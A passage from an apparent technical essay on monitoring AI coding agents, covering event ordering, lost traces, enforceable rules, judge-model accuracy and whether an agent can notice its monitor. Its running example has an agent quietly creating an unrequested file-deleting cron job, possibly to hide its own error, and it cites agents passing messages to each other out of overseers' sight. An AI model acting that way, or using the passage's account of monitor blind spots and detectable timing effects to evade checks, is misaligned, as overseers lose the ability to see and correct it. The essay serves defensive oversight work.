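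A mismatch can happen without ill intent. In one of the manual's examples, a signal interrupts the paused call, the program moves on and reuses the memory, and the supervisor then reads meaningless bytes where the path used to be. The supervisor can guard against this by checking with the kernel, after each read and before using the result, that the call is still waiting. If the kernel restarts an interrupted call, the supervisor may also receive several notices for that one call, and a monitor that recorded each notice would report actions that never took place.

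A safer design checks and uses the same copy of the path. In step 4, a supervisor that carries out the action itself can use the path it has already read and checked. A recorder can place its probe after the point where the kernel makes its own copy of the path. It can also record both the start and the end of each call, since a record of the start shows only that a process tried to do something, not whether it succeeded.

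Tool calls have the same problem. A hook may record that the agent asked to run `check.sh` and save the script's text. If a colleague then updates the script before the shell opens it, the saved text is not what ran.

### When receipt appears to come before sending

A monitor can usually put events from one machine in order. An inotify queue is ordered, and eAudit's records include timestamps for sorting events from different cores. Events from different machines are harder to order because the machines' clocks rarely agree exactly.

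Suppose the agent runs its tests on a separate server, each machine has its own sidecar, and the server's clock is 40 milliseconds behind the clock on the agent's machine. The agent's machine sends the request to run the tests at 14:07:02.100 by its own clock. The request arrives 5 milliseconds later, at 14:07:02.105 by that clock, but the server's clock shows 14:07:02.065. The combined trace therefore shows the server receiving the request 35 milliseconds before the agent sends it.

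A reader would notice this mistake because the sequence is impossible, but other mistakes look plausible. If the agent deletes a directory on one machine 20 milliseconds before the operator sends a stop command from another, the same clock difference could make the deletion appear to come after the command. A reader might then conclude that the agent ignored an instruction it hadn't yet received.

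Timestamps on messages sent in both directions can be used to correct for the difference between two clocks. If the clock of the machine receiving a request is 40 milliseconds behind the sender's, and each message takes 5 milliseconds, the request seems to take 5 − 40 = −35 milliseconds and the reply seems to take 5 + 40 = 45. Half the difference between the two, (45 − (−35)) / 2, is 40 milliseconds, which is the clock difference. The calculation assumes that both messages take equally long. Because the two delays add up to 10 milliseconds, unequal delays would make the estimate wrong by at most 5.

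Leslie Lamport showed in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) how to order related events without comparing the machines' system clocks. Each machine keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and adds one for every event. It includes the current count in each message, and the receiver sets its counter to one more than the larger of the two counts, so receipt always has a higher number than sending. If the agent's machine sends a request as event 8 and the server's counter is at 3, the server records its receipt as event 9.

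A lower number doesn't always mean that an event came first. Event 3 on the server and event 8 on the agent's machine may be unrelated, and the counters don't show which was earlier. Vector clocks show when events are unrelated by keeping a separate count for each machine. The request has the vector (8, 0) and its receipt has (8, 4), which is at least as large in both positions, so the request could have influenced the receipt. The server's earlier event has (0, 3). Neither (8, 0) nor (0, 3) is at least as large as the other in both positions, so no chain of messages leads from one event to the other.

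Logical clocks are harder to add from outside because every message has to include the count, and a sidecar that only observes can't insert it. Such a sidecar can still match sends with receipts, for example by the connection and the position of the data within it, and order events knowing that each send came before its receipt.

Similar problems arise when a monitor describes the state of several machines at one moment. Suppose one agent hands a task to another. If the monitor records the first agent's state before the handover and the second agent's state after it, both seem to have the task. Özalp Babaoglu and Keith Marzullo, in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (1993), call such a combined state inconsistent because it includes the receipt of a message but not its sending. If the monitor records the second agent before the handover and the first agent after it, neither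 seems to have the task. This combined state is consistent because the message may still be in transit, and a monitor that also tracked such messages would find the task.

A consistent state is one that could have occurred, given the messages, but it may never have. Babaoglu and Marzullo therefore distinguish between a condition that held in some possible ordering of the events and one that held in every possible ordering. If an alert reports that two agents were editing `invoice.py` at the same time, the operator needs to know whether the monitor established this for every possible ordering or only for some.

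### What a quiet trace can mean

The last two entries in the invoice trace are from 14:08:15. An operator who opens the trace at 14:20 can't tell whether the agent has finished, is waiting for a slow reply from the model, or is still working while its events sit in a queue. The sidecar may also have crashed just after recording those entries.

A monitor can be unable to tell a process that has ended from an idle one. If a seccomp supervisor requests the next notification after the monitored process has ended, the request waits instead of returning an error, which the Linux manual lists as a bug. The manual also describes a workaround, which is to use a different call on the same file descriptor that reports when the last process using the filter has ended.

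A heartbeat is a short message that the sidecar sends at regular intervals, even if nothing has happened. If the sidecar sends one every ten seconds and the operator's system raises an alarm after three are missed, the operator learns of a crash in about half a minute. A shorter limit would detect crashes sooner but cause more false alarms when the network is slow. No limit eliminates the uncertainty, because a very late message looks the same as one the sidecar never sent.

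Sequence numbers reveal losses within the trace. If the events in storage have the numbers 4,011, 4,012 and 4,016, three are missing. The monitor has to assign the numbers before any point where it can lose events. If it numbered them only after reading them from the queue, the sequence would have no gaps even if the queue had overflowed. Sequence numbers can't reveal the loss of events at the end of the trace, because no number follows them.

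A heartbeat that includes the latest sequence number solves that. Suppose another machine stores the trace and has lines 1 to 7, and the heartbeat at 14:08:20 gives the latest number as 9. Lines 8 and 9 are missing or late, and in the invoice case they would be the two about `crontab`. The operator can then interpret a quiet trace roughly as follows.

| Heartbeats | Sequence numbers | Possible explanations |
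|---|---|---|
| arriving | latest number unchanged | the agent is idle, its actions are outside the vantage point, or a probe has stopped working |
| arriving | latest number rising, events arrive late | the path from the monitor to storage is slow |
| arriving | numbers missing from storage for good | events lost |
| not arriving | unknown | the monitor, the machine or the network has failed |

The ambiguity in the first row remains because a heartbeat shows only that the process sending it is running. The sidecar can test more of the path by regularly starting a harmless program in a container of its own and checking that the event appears in the trace. If the event is missing, the probe, the queue or the storage isn't working, or an exclusion rule is too broad.

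US government guidance now includes checks of this kind. In May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* gave the cybersecurity agency CISA 90 days to produce a reference architecture for logging, which CISA released in August. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, one appendix of the architecture helps agencies check whether a logging plan works in practice, including whether they can detect when logging has degraded. CISA also warns that even a fully connected log source can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps.

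### Evidence erased by routine maintenance

Operators may delete even a complete, correctly ordered trace before anyone needs it, because audit logs are large. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, three minutes of the mail-server simulation produced 9 gigabytes of logs with sysdig, 26 with `auditd` and 41 with CamFlow. Even at a tenth of sysdig's rate, one machine would produce more than 400 gigabytes a day.

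US agencies had trouble with such volumes under a 2021 memorandum. Federal News Network quotes OMB's conclusion that keeping vast amounts of log data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the current federal baseline, logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA advises moving older data to cheaper storage and identifying which records need protection from change. It also warns against keeping only a processed version of an event, because processing can remove details that an investigator later needs.

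Maintenance can also erase evidence that nobody thought of as a log. The agent's nightly job deletes old test output, which might have shown when an invoice total first went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger example. In the weeks before the incident, agents in training and evaluation runs had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that distributes software packages. The server failed on 4 July 2026, and the security team's later rebuild also cleared the messages.

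The leaders of the response didn't know the messages existed, although another team at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity in late May. The leaders were repairing a server and removing exposed credentials, and a rebuild is a normal way to do that. Saving a copy of the disk first would have preserved the messages even if nobody recognised their importance.

Some traces of the earlier exchanges survived the rebuild. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message to 12 May and quotes the agent's reasoning. That information presumably came from the stored records of the training run, which were not on the rebuilt server.

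## What can be concluded from a complete record

Suppose the operator in the invoice case has a complete record, containing the whole conversation and every event on the machine, with the events in the right order and linked to the right model reply. One line of this trace establishes that the agent ran `crontab`. But even a complete record may not answer questions that depend on what happens after the trace ends, what the agent would have done with different files, or why it acted.

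### Safety and liveness properties

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never changes the scheduler's list." The agent breaks this rule at 14:08:15, and even if it deleted the job a minute later, it would still have changed the list. Every run that violates a safety property reaches a point after which nothing can undo the violation.

A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "after editing a project file, the agent eventually runs the tests". At 14:06:40 the agent has edited three files without testing them. It hasn't broken the rule, because it can still run the tests, and it does 22 seconds later. While a run continues, its trace can't violate a liveness property, because some continuation would always satisfy the rule.

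Many instructions combine a safety property, which forbids something, with a liveness property, which requires something. For example, "Repair the test without touching the scheduler" forbids changes to the scheduler and requires a repaired test. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds on the result that every rule about individual runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

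### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. His argument has three parts:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor doesn't know what comes next. If the run so far breaks the rule, the program might end right there, so the monitor has to stop it even if a later step would have put things right. An enforceable rule must therefore treat a run that has gone wrong as wrong for good.
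3. If the monitor rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The rule about testing after an edit fails the second condition. To enforce it, the monitor would have to stop the agent at its first edit, because the agent would not yet have run the tests.

For many safety properties, the monitor needs to store very little information. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for which the monitor only has to store whether the program has read one. He warns that such a rule depends on a complete list of the ways to send a message. With an agent, it is easy to overlook the harness's requests to the model's host. If the agent reads a customer list, the harness sends the contents to that host on the next turn, so the monitor would stop every such run at once unless the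 operator exempted the host.

In another of his examples, a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who takes no further action also obeys it. Similarly, a monitor could require that the agent's next action after an edit be a test run, and an agent that ended the session after the edit would comply.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the monitor can stop the program in time, which a sidecar that reads inotify events can't do. Even a monitor that can stop the program can't enforce some safety properties. One example is "No process waits more than 60 seconds for a file", because time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor could enforce this property if the limit were 60 steps of the program instead.

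Schneider also assumes that the monitor has limited memory, that it receives a correct and complete account of the program's steps, and that the program can't alter the monitor. He expects the memory limit to matter little in practice. He leaves out tools that analyse a program's code in advance, because they have information about runs that haven't happened. An agent's code wouldn't reveal much about those runs, since the model chooses the actions as it goes.

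### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. It proves that these monitors can also enforce some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties. It requires a monitor to be sound, so that the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent, so that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that was already acceptable.

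The basic technique is to hold back an action while it would break the rule and release it once it no longer would. Take the rule "the agent tells the operator about every job it schedules". The monitor intercepts `crontab` at 14:08:15 and holds the command until the agent mentions the job in its closing message. If the agent never mentions it, the job is never created, so the rule holds either way.

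This example also shows why holding back an action is harder with agents. In Ligatti and colleagues' model, the monitor receives the sequence of actions that the program attempts, and holding one back doesn't change the rest. An agent, however, reads the result of each tool call before it chooses the next. If the monitor holds back `crontab` and the harness waits for it to finish, the agent never reaches its closing message. The monitor could return a fake success message, but if the agent then listed the scheduled jobs and found none, it might start looking for a fault that the monitor had caused. Holding back an action is more practical when the agent doesn't need the result, as with an email that can wait in an outbox.

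### Satisfied, violated or undecided

An operator who only wants to know whether the agent kept to a rule doesn't need to enforce it. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses three verdicts for a run still in progress. The rule is violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is undecided. A rule is monitorable at a given point in a run if the monitor could still reach a definite verdict.

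The table gives the verdicts on four rules at different times in the invoice case, where "edit" means a change to a project file.

| Rule | 14:06:40, third edit | 14:07:06, tests pass | 14:08:15, `crontab` | After the run has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never runs `crontab` | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
| The agent runs the tests before its first edit | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
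| After every edit, the agent eventually runs the tests | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| After every edit, the agent runs the tests within two minutes | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses "every request is eventually answered" as an example of a rule that a monitor can never decide. The third rule has the same form. Its verdict stays undecided for as long as the run continues because, however long the trace is, the run could still satisfy the rule by answering all outstanding requests and receiving no new ones, or break it by receiving a new request that never gets an answer.

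Bauer and colleagues therefore divide "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the third rule, the verdict would be "presumably false" at 14:06:40, when the agent has untested edits, and "presumably true" at 14:07:06. These verdicts are useful to someone watching the session, but the next event can reverse them.

With a deadline, the monitor can at least detect a violation. If the agent hadn't started the tests by 14:07:31, two minutes after its first edit, it would have broken the fourth rule, and no later test run could have changed that. The monitor needs a clock for this, because no event marks a missed deadline. But while the agent is running, the monitor can't declare the rule satisfied, because the agent could still edit another file and not test it.

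All four rules can be decided once a run ends, because nothing more can happen in it. But everything the rule covers must have ended too. For example, an agent's session may end in the afternoon while a job it created keeps deleting files every night. A rule such as "nothing the agent sets up ever deletes an invoice" then stays undecided for as long as the job exists.

### Questions that need more than one run

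Suppose the agent reads the project's customer list, which includes a Swiss customer, and then requests a web page about rounding amounts in Swiss francs. The trace shows that the agent read the list first, but not whether the list affected the request, because `invoice.py` may also mention francs and give the agent another reason to look them up. To find out, the operator could repeat the run with the Swiss customer removed and everything else unchanged. If the agent still looked up francs, the list wasn't needed to explain the request.

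Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of rule a hyperproperty. It applies to the set of runs a system can produce, so no single run can show whether the system satisfies it. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. In one version, every run with secret inputs must have a counterpart without them that looks the same from outside. A monitor that has only one of the two runs can't check this. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), a recent overview of the field, applies the same point to questions about a system's knowledge and robustness.

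Hyperproperties can also concern performance. A rule that each session's average response time must stay below one second applies to individual runs. The same limit on the average over all sessions is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow session is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

If two runs of a deterministic program have the same inputs except for the secret, any difference an outsider can observe between them proves that information leaked. But an agent can behave differently in two runs with the same inputs, as Bühler and colleagues saw when only one of three runs used general web search. The operator would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent asked about francs.

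A monitor can avoid the comparison by enforcing a stricter rule. If it blocks all outside connections after the agent has read the customer list, nothing from the list can leave through those connections, but harmless requests are blocked too. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce stricter rules of this kind.

Blocking only some outputs removes behaviour from a system, which can't break a safety property but can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An outsider who sees a 1 can't be sure that the secret is 1, because the system can output either value whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

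### Identical traces and different reasons

An engineer sometimes has to infer an event that no sensor recorded. For example, a rise in pressure when a pump starts may mean that a valve has stuck shut. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) defines when such an inference is possible. A hidden fault is diagnosable if, after some limited number of further events, the observations always rule out every fault-free explanation. If the system could indefinitely produce observations that fit both a fault and normal operation, the fault isn't diagnosable, and recording for longer doesn't help. Applying the definition requires a model of everything the system can do.

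We can treat an agent's reason for acting as a hidden event of this sort. Two agents could produce the same invoice trace line for line and write the same closing message for different reasons, and nothing in the trace would distinguish them. One might have set up the nightly job to save disk space and thought it too trivial to mention. The other might have wanted to delete old test output because it showed that the agent itself had introduced the rounding error in an earlier session.

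If the two agents' reasons lead them to act differently later, the operator may be able to tell them apart. For example, the operator could ask for all test output to be kept for a year. The agent that wanted to save space would probably remove the job and perhaps suggest compressing the files. The other agent might do the same, and then this test would not distinguish them. If the two agents behaved identically in every situation that arose, no record of their behaviour could show that their reasons differed.

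A complete trace can still rule out some reasons. If the agent never opened the old test output in any session and nobody told it what the files contained, it could hardly have known they were incriminating. If the harness saves the model's written reasoning, a passage about hiding the earlier mistake would be strong evidence of that motive. The absence of such a passage would prove little, since an agent with that motive could also write a note about disk space.

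Behaviour that fits a suspicion often fits innocent explanations nearly as well. Suppose an agent trying to hide a job leaves it out of the closing message 95% of the time, and an agent with no such aim leaves it out 60% of the time because it writes short summaries. If the operator initially thought there was a 1% chance of concealment, the omission multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance to only about 1.6%.

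From a complete record, the operator can report that the agent set up a job nobody had asked for and didn't mention it. To report that the agent concealed the job, the operator would need further evidence of its motive, such as a comparison between runs in which an agent trying to hide the job would act differently from one trying to be tidy. The first statement is enough for many decisions. For example, an unrequested job that deletes files needs review whatever the agent's motive was.

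### Nine true alerts among 1,009

When the trace isn't enough to answer a question, a monitor can still estimate which sessions deserve a closer look. The usefulness of its alerts depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 10 sessions in a million involve a serious problem, and that the monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. It would miss one serious session and raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a person would spend about 168 hours finding the nine real cases.

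If π is the share of sessions with the problem, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). With π this small, reducing f helps far more than increasing d:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
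| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The operator could run the 1,009 alerts through a second monitor with the same error rates as the first. If the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, about eight true alerts and one false one would remain. These numbers are optimistic, because a session that misleads one monitor, such as a legitimate clean-up that deletes thousands of files, will often mislead another.

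The same monitor would work very well on a common problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found a false or unsupported claim in about 37% of work reports. In a thousand such reports, a monitor with these error rates would raise 333 true alerts and probably no more than one or two false ones.

### How accurately models review traces

In practice, the error rates are hard to know. Many systems, including AgentSight, use a language model, called a judge, to read and assess the trace. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples of question answering, programming and reasoning. Half of the samples contained misbehaviour, and the other half were harmless counterparts for the same tasks. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, and open-source models missed more than proprietary ones.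 Training a small model on 153,581 further examples mainly improved its detection of misbehaviour similar to that in the training data.

Half of the benchmark's samples are bad, so it is a poor guide to how many alerts would be correct in everyday use. In a test set like this, 99.9% of alerts from the monitor in the invented example would be correct, compared with 0.9% in the million sessions. The samples also leave out the hardest judgements about intent. Because gaming a task is often difficult to distinguish from incompetence, Yang and colleagues kept only tasks with a clear pair of good and bad responses. They counted a response as gaming only if two experts agreed that the model was trying to appear successful while going against the task's purpose.

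A judge can also appear to detect faults it has no way of detecting. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) created 400 runs of a simulated support desk, inserting single faults into correct runs so that the right verdict was always known. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It saw the same input for the matching fault-free runs, so it must have flagged those at the same rate. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate for fault-free runs from the rate for faulty ones, which gives zero here.

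When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 fault-free runs. This is a strong argument for giving a judge the full trace, but 100 runs aren't enough to establish a low false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, or up to 36,000 false alarms in a million sessions. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 fault-free runs with no false alarms. The test also used a simulated support desk with scripted faults, which is much tidier than a coding session.

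Judges did worse in a larger test on a different problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined cases where an agent claimed success but the state of its environment showed it had failed. The study used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 1,879 from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. It scored judges on how well they ranked runs by suspicion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No combination of five judges and five prompts scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task description, and judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

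These classifiers were trained on labelled runs in the same environments, so an operator with a different agent would need new labelled examples. The operator may not need a judge for this problem, because a monitor that can inspect the final state of the files can often check the claim directly.

Two methods of reviewing traces can agree on most of them largely by chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether the evidence an agent had gathered supported its answer: formal rules about the order of the agent's steps, and a judge that read the same 1,917 traces. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but the rules accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time, mostly by both rejecting an answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

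The percentages reported in *AgentLTL* imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both the judge and the rules, so more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rules. This doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that the judge treated passing the rules as necessary but not sufficient. The comparison also can't establish which method was right more often, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

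A good judge doesn't help if the system doesn't use its output. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automatic check that decided whether a conversation had failed caught none of them. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 55%).

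The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use the scores from this form. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed test. The result therefore applies to one company's system and doesn't measure how well models can review conversations. Because the judge commented on 57% of conversations, its notes would also give a person little help in deciding which to read.

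Zhang and colleagues also summarise two evaluations from 2025. Jain and others tested judges on single replies and found that they rejected fewer than a quarter of bad answers. They also found that overall accuracy looked better because most answers were good. Lù and others compared judges on recorded sessions of web-browsing agents and found that no judge was best across all of them. Both evaluations tested older models, so their figures may not apply to current judges.

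*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so an operator can't assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. When problems are rare, even a small change in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimated number of cases. An operator who knows both error rates exactly can estimate the share of sessions with real cases by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the alert rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 1,009 alerts in a million sessions give an estimate of 10 cases. If a new agent's longer sessions raise the false-alarm rate to 0.11%, there are 1,109 alerts, and an operator still using the old rate would estimate about 121 cases when there are still only 10.

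*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes correcting a judge's results only where its measured error rates cover the agent being evaluated, and having people check a random sample of sessions. This protocol has not yet been run on real agents with live judges. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes validated monitoring methods as nascent and lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

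A random sample can show that a judge's false-alarm rate has changed, but it is a poor way to find rare cases. If there are 10 serious cases in a million sessions, someone who reads 1,000 random sessions has about a 1% chance of finding any.

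## Monitoring that the agent does not notice

A sample of sessions describes an agent's ordinary behaviour only if the monitor hasn't changed that behaviour. Operators therefore often want a monitor that the agent doesn't notice. This can mean that the agent doesn't know a monitor exists, that it can't read what the monitor records, or that its surroundings behave exactly as they would without the monitor, a property called non-interference. These four versions of the invoice sidecar show that a monitor can have some of these properties without the others.

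| Sidecar | Agent knows of it | Agent can read the record | Surroundings unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt mentions it, and it has its own processor and disk | yes | no | yes, or very nearly |
| Nobody mentions it, and `trace.log` is in the project directory, which the agent never lists | no | yes | no |
| Nobody mentions it and its trace is private, but its disk use makes a test time out | no | no | no |
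| The prompt mentions it and gives the location of `trace.log` | yes | yes | no |

If the agent can read the monitor's record, the monitor has changed the agent's surroundings, because what the agent reads depends on the monitor. The agent therefore cannot read the record of a non-interfering monitor. It may still know about the monitor, as in the first row, provided that the prompt contains the same notice whether or not the monitor runs.

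The word "transparent" can hide these differences. Bao and colleagues call AgentLoupe transparent to the application because it requires no changes to the agent's code. That makes it easier to install but doesn't imply any of the three properties.

### Non-interference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined non-interference for systems with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A user can be a program, so the sidecar and the agent can each count as a user.

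For the formal version, let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let p(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands, and let see(u, w) be what the system shows user u after w. The first group does not interfere with the second if

see(u, w) = see(u, p(w))

for every possible sequence w and every user u in the second group.

Suppose the agent saves `rounding.py`, the sidecar writes a line to a new `trace.log` in the same directory, and the agent then lists the directory. The listing includes `trace.log` only because of the sidecar's command, so the sidecar interferes with the agent. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example with a file that doesn't exist at the start. If one group of users doesn't interfere with another, the system always reports to the second group that the file doesn't exist, whatever the first group has done with it.

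Moving `trace.log` to a private directory solves this case, but the definition covers every sequence. If the two programs share a nearly full disk, the sidecar's records may fill it and make the agent's next save fail.

Nobody can test every sequence one by one. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that needs only conditions on single steps. The person checking the system first decides which of its states look the same to the agent, and then shows that:

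1. the sidecar's commands never change how the system looks to the agent;
2. two states that look the same still look the same after the same command;
3. two states that look the same give the agent the same output.

A sidecar that shares a disk with the agent can't be guaranteed to go unnoticed, because its commands change the amount of free space. If the definition of "looks the same to the agent" ignores free space, a save can succeed in one state and fail in another that looks identical. If the definition includes free space, the sidecar's commands change how the system looks to the agent. Giving the sidecar its own disk removes the problem.

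The definition limits only the sidecar's effect on the agent, since the agent has to affect the sidecar for there to be anything to record. It also excludes some useful monitors that interfere by design, such as those that block actions, or Apollo Research's Watcher when it inserts a suggestion into the agent's context.

An operator may want to allow interference by one route. For example, a script might pass the sidecar's alerts to the agent, but only after the operator approves them. Rushby's report defines a policy for such cases, based on work by Haigh and Young, in which one party may affect another only through a named intermediary. His main example is a network device that may send out the body of a message only through its encryption unit.

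Goguen and Meseguer's model covers only what users see of the system, but users may also learn things elsewhere. For example, an agent trained on articles about monitoring could expect a monitor even if the monitor never interfered.

### The probe effect

A related problem in debugging is the probe effect, in which measuring a program changes its behaviour, often by altering its timing.

Suppose the invoicing software has two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One writes today's exchange rate to a file. The other opens 200 customer files and then reads the rate, usually one millisecond too early, so it uses yesterday's rate and a test fails. A monitor that adds 10 microseconds to each file opening delays the second thread by two milliseconds. The thread now reads today's rate, and the test passes as long as the monitor is running.

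Such a small delay can change the rest of an agent's session, because the test result goes back to the model. The monitored agent reports that everything works, when without the monitor it would have looked for the fault and perhaps edited several more files.

Kasikci, Cui and colleagues (2017) warn that tools for recording and replaying programs can hide bugs that depend on timing. Mozilla's tool rr, for example, makes threads take turns, so a bug that needs two threads to run at once may not appear. Ronsse and De Bosschere (2000), in *Non-intrusive on-the-fly data race detection using execution replay*, disturbed the program less by recording with little overhead during the run and doing the slower analysis on a replay. They report almost no probe effect. A sidecar can similarly save events during the session and interpret them later.

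Their recording also has low enough overhead to leave on permanently. Leaving the monitor on would help with agents too, because it would then disturb them in both testing and ordinary use.

### Ether's five requirements

Malware analysts have a stronger reason to avoid disturbing what they observe, because some malicious programs behave differently under analysis. *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) presents an analyser that uses a processor's virtualization features to stay hidden from such programs.

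Dinaburg and colleagues compare an environment E with an environment A, which is E plus the analyser. The analyser is transparent if no check a program could make gives a different result in A than in E. Since nobody can list every possible check, they prove that transparency is equivalent to every program executing the same sequence of instructions in both environments. Both runs start with the same instruction. If everything the program can observe is the same at one step, the next instruction must be the same too, and so on to the end.

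From this they derive five requirements:

1. The analyser has more privilege than the program can ever gain, and its code and data are out of the program's reach.
2. If the analyser causes side effects, the program can reach them only through operations that the analyser can intercept, so it can hide them.
3. Ordinary instructions have the same effect with and without the analyser.
4. When an instruction passes control to a more privileged layer, the program gets the same result as before and continues from the same place.
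5. Every measurement of time gives the program the value it would have got without the analyser.

To meet the fifth requirement, the analyser has to correct the clock that the program reads. If an operation normally takes 3 microseconds and takes 10 with the analyser, the analyser has to subtract 7 from the time the program reads. This works if the analyser performs the original operation and adds work of its own, because it can time the added work. If it replaces the operation, it can't easily determine how long the original would have taken. Dinaburg and colleagues call identical timing very difficult to achieve in practice, and they acknowledge that Ether can't control clocks outside the machine.

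Ether hides the analyser inside a virtual machine but doesn't try to hide the virtual machine. An operator can make the same choice. If the agent always works in a container, the monitored container should be compared with the same container without a monitor. Transparency also involved trade-offs. Yan, Jayachandra and colleagues credit Ether with good transparency but describe its efficiency and support for detailed analysis as weak.

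A sidecar with kernel probes can come close to the first four requirements if the agent runs as an ordinary user and the trace is stored elsewhere. It doesn't meet the fifth, because it slows the agent a little and doesn't adjust the clock to hide the delay. The proof also assumes that both runs receive the same outside inputs. For a harness, those inputs include the model's replies, which can vary between runs even without a monitor.

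### Why perfect transparency is impractical

*Compatibility is Not Transparency*, published by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues a year before Ether, argued that nobody could build a hypervisor indistinguishable from real hardware. Some researchers had hoped to build one because virtual machines already ran ordinary software correctly and quickly, but Garfinkel and colleagues answered that this is a much weaker requirement than looking identical under close inspection. A hypervisor needs some of the machine's memory and processor time, and it makes some operations slower and others faster.

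The hypervisor could slow the virtual machine's clock to hide its own delays, but then every other indication of time would have to agree with that clock. At the extreme, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole computer cycle by cycle, which Garfinkel and colleagues estimate is about 25,000 times slower than normal. The four-second test run in the invoice case would take nearly 28 hours. Even this would fail if the agent had a network connection, because clocks elsewhere keep normal time, and the virtual machine's clock would fall further behind them as the hypervisor spent more time on hiding.

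This argument concerns a determined adversary looking for any difference. Most operators need only a monitor that doesn't change the agent's work. Garfinkel and colleagues also expected the detection of virtual machines to matter less as they became common, because malware that refused to run in them would give up many of its targets. Similarly, if every session has a monitor, an agent can't tell one session from another by noticing it.

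### Comparing runs with and without the monitor

An experiment can measure how much a monitor disturbs an agent, though it can't prove that the monitor has no effect. The operator gives the agent the same task many times, with the same model version and a fresh copy of the project each time, and turns the monitor on for half of the runs. The order of monitored and unmonitored runs should be random, so that a temporary slowdown at the model's host doesn't affect mainly one group. The operator should also decide in advance what to compare, such as completion time, the number of tool calls or the share of runs that pass the tests.

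If run times have a standard deviation σ and the operator wants to detect a difference δ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

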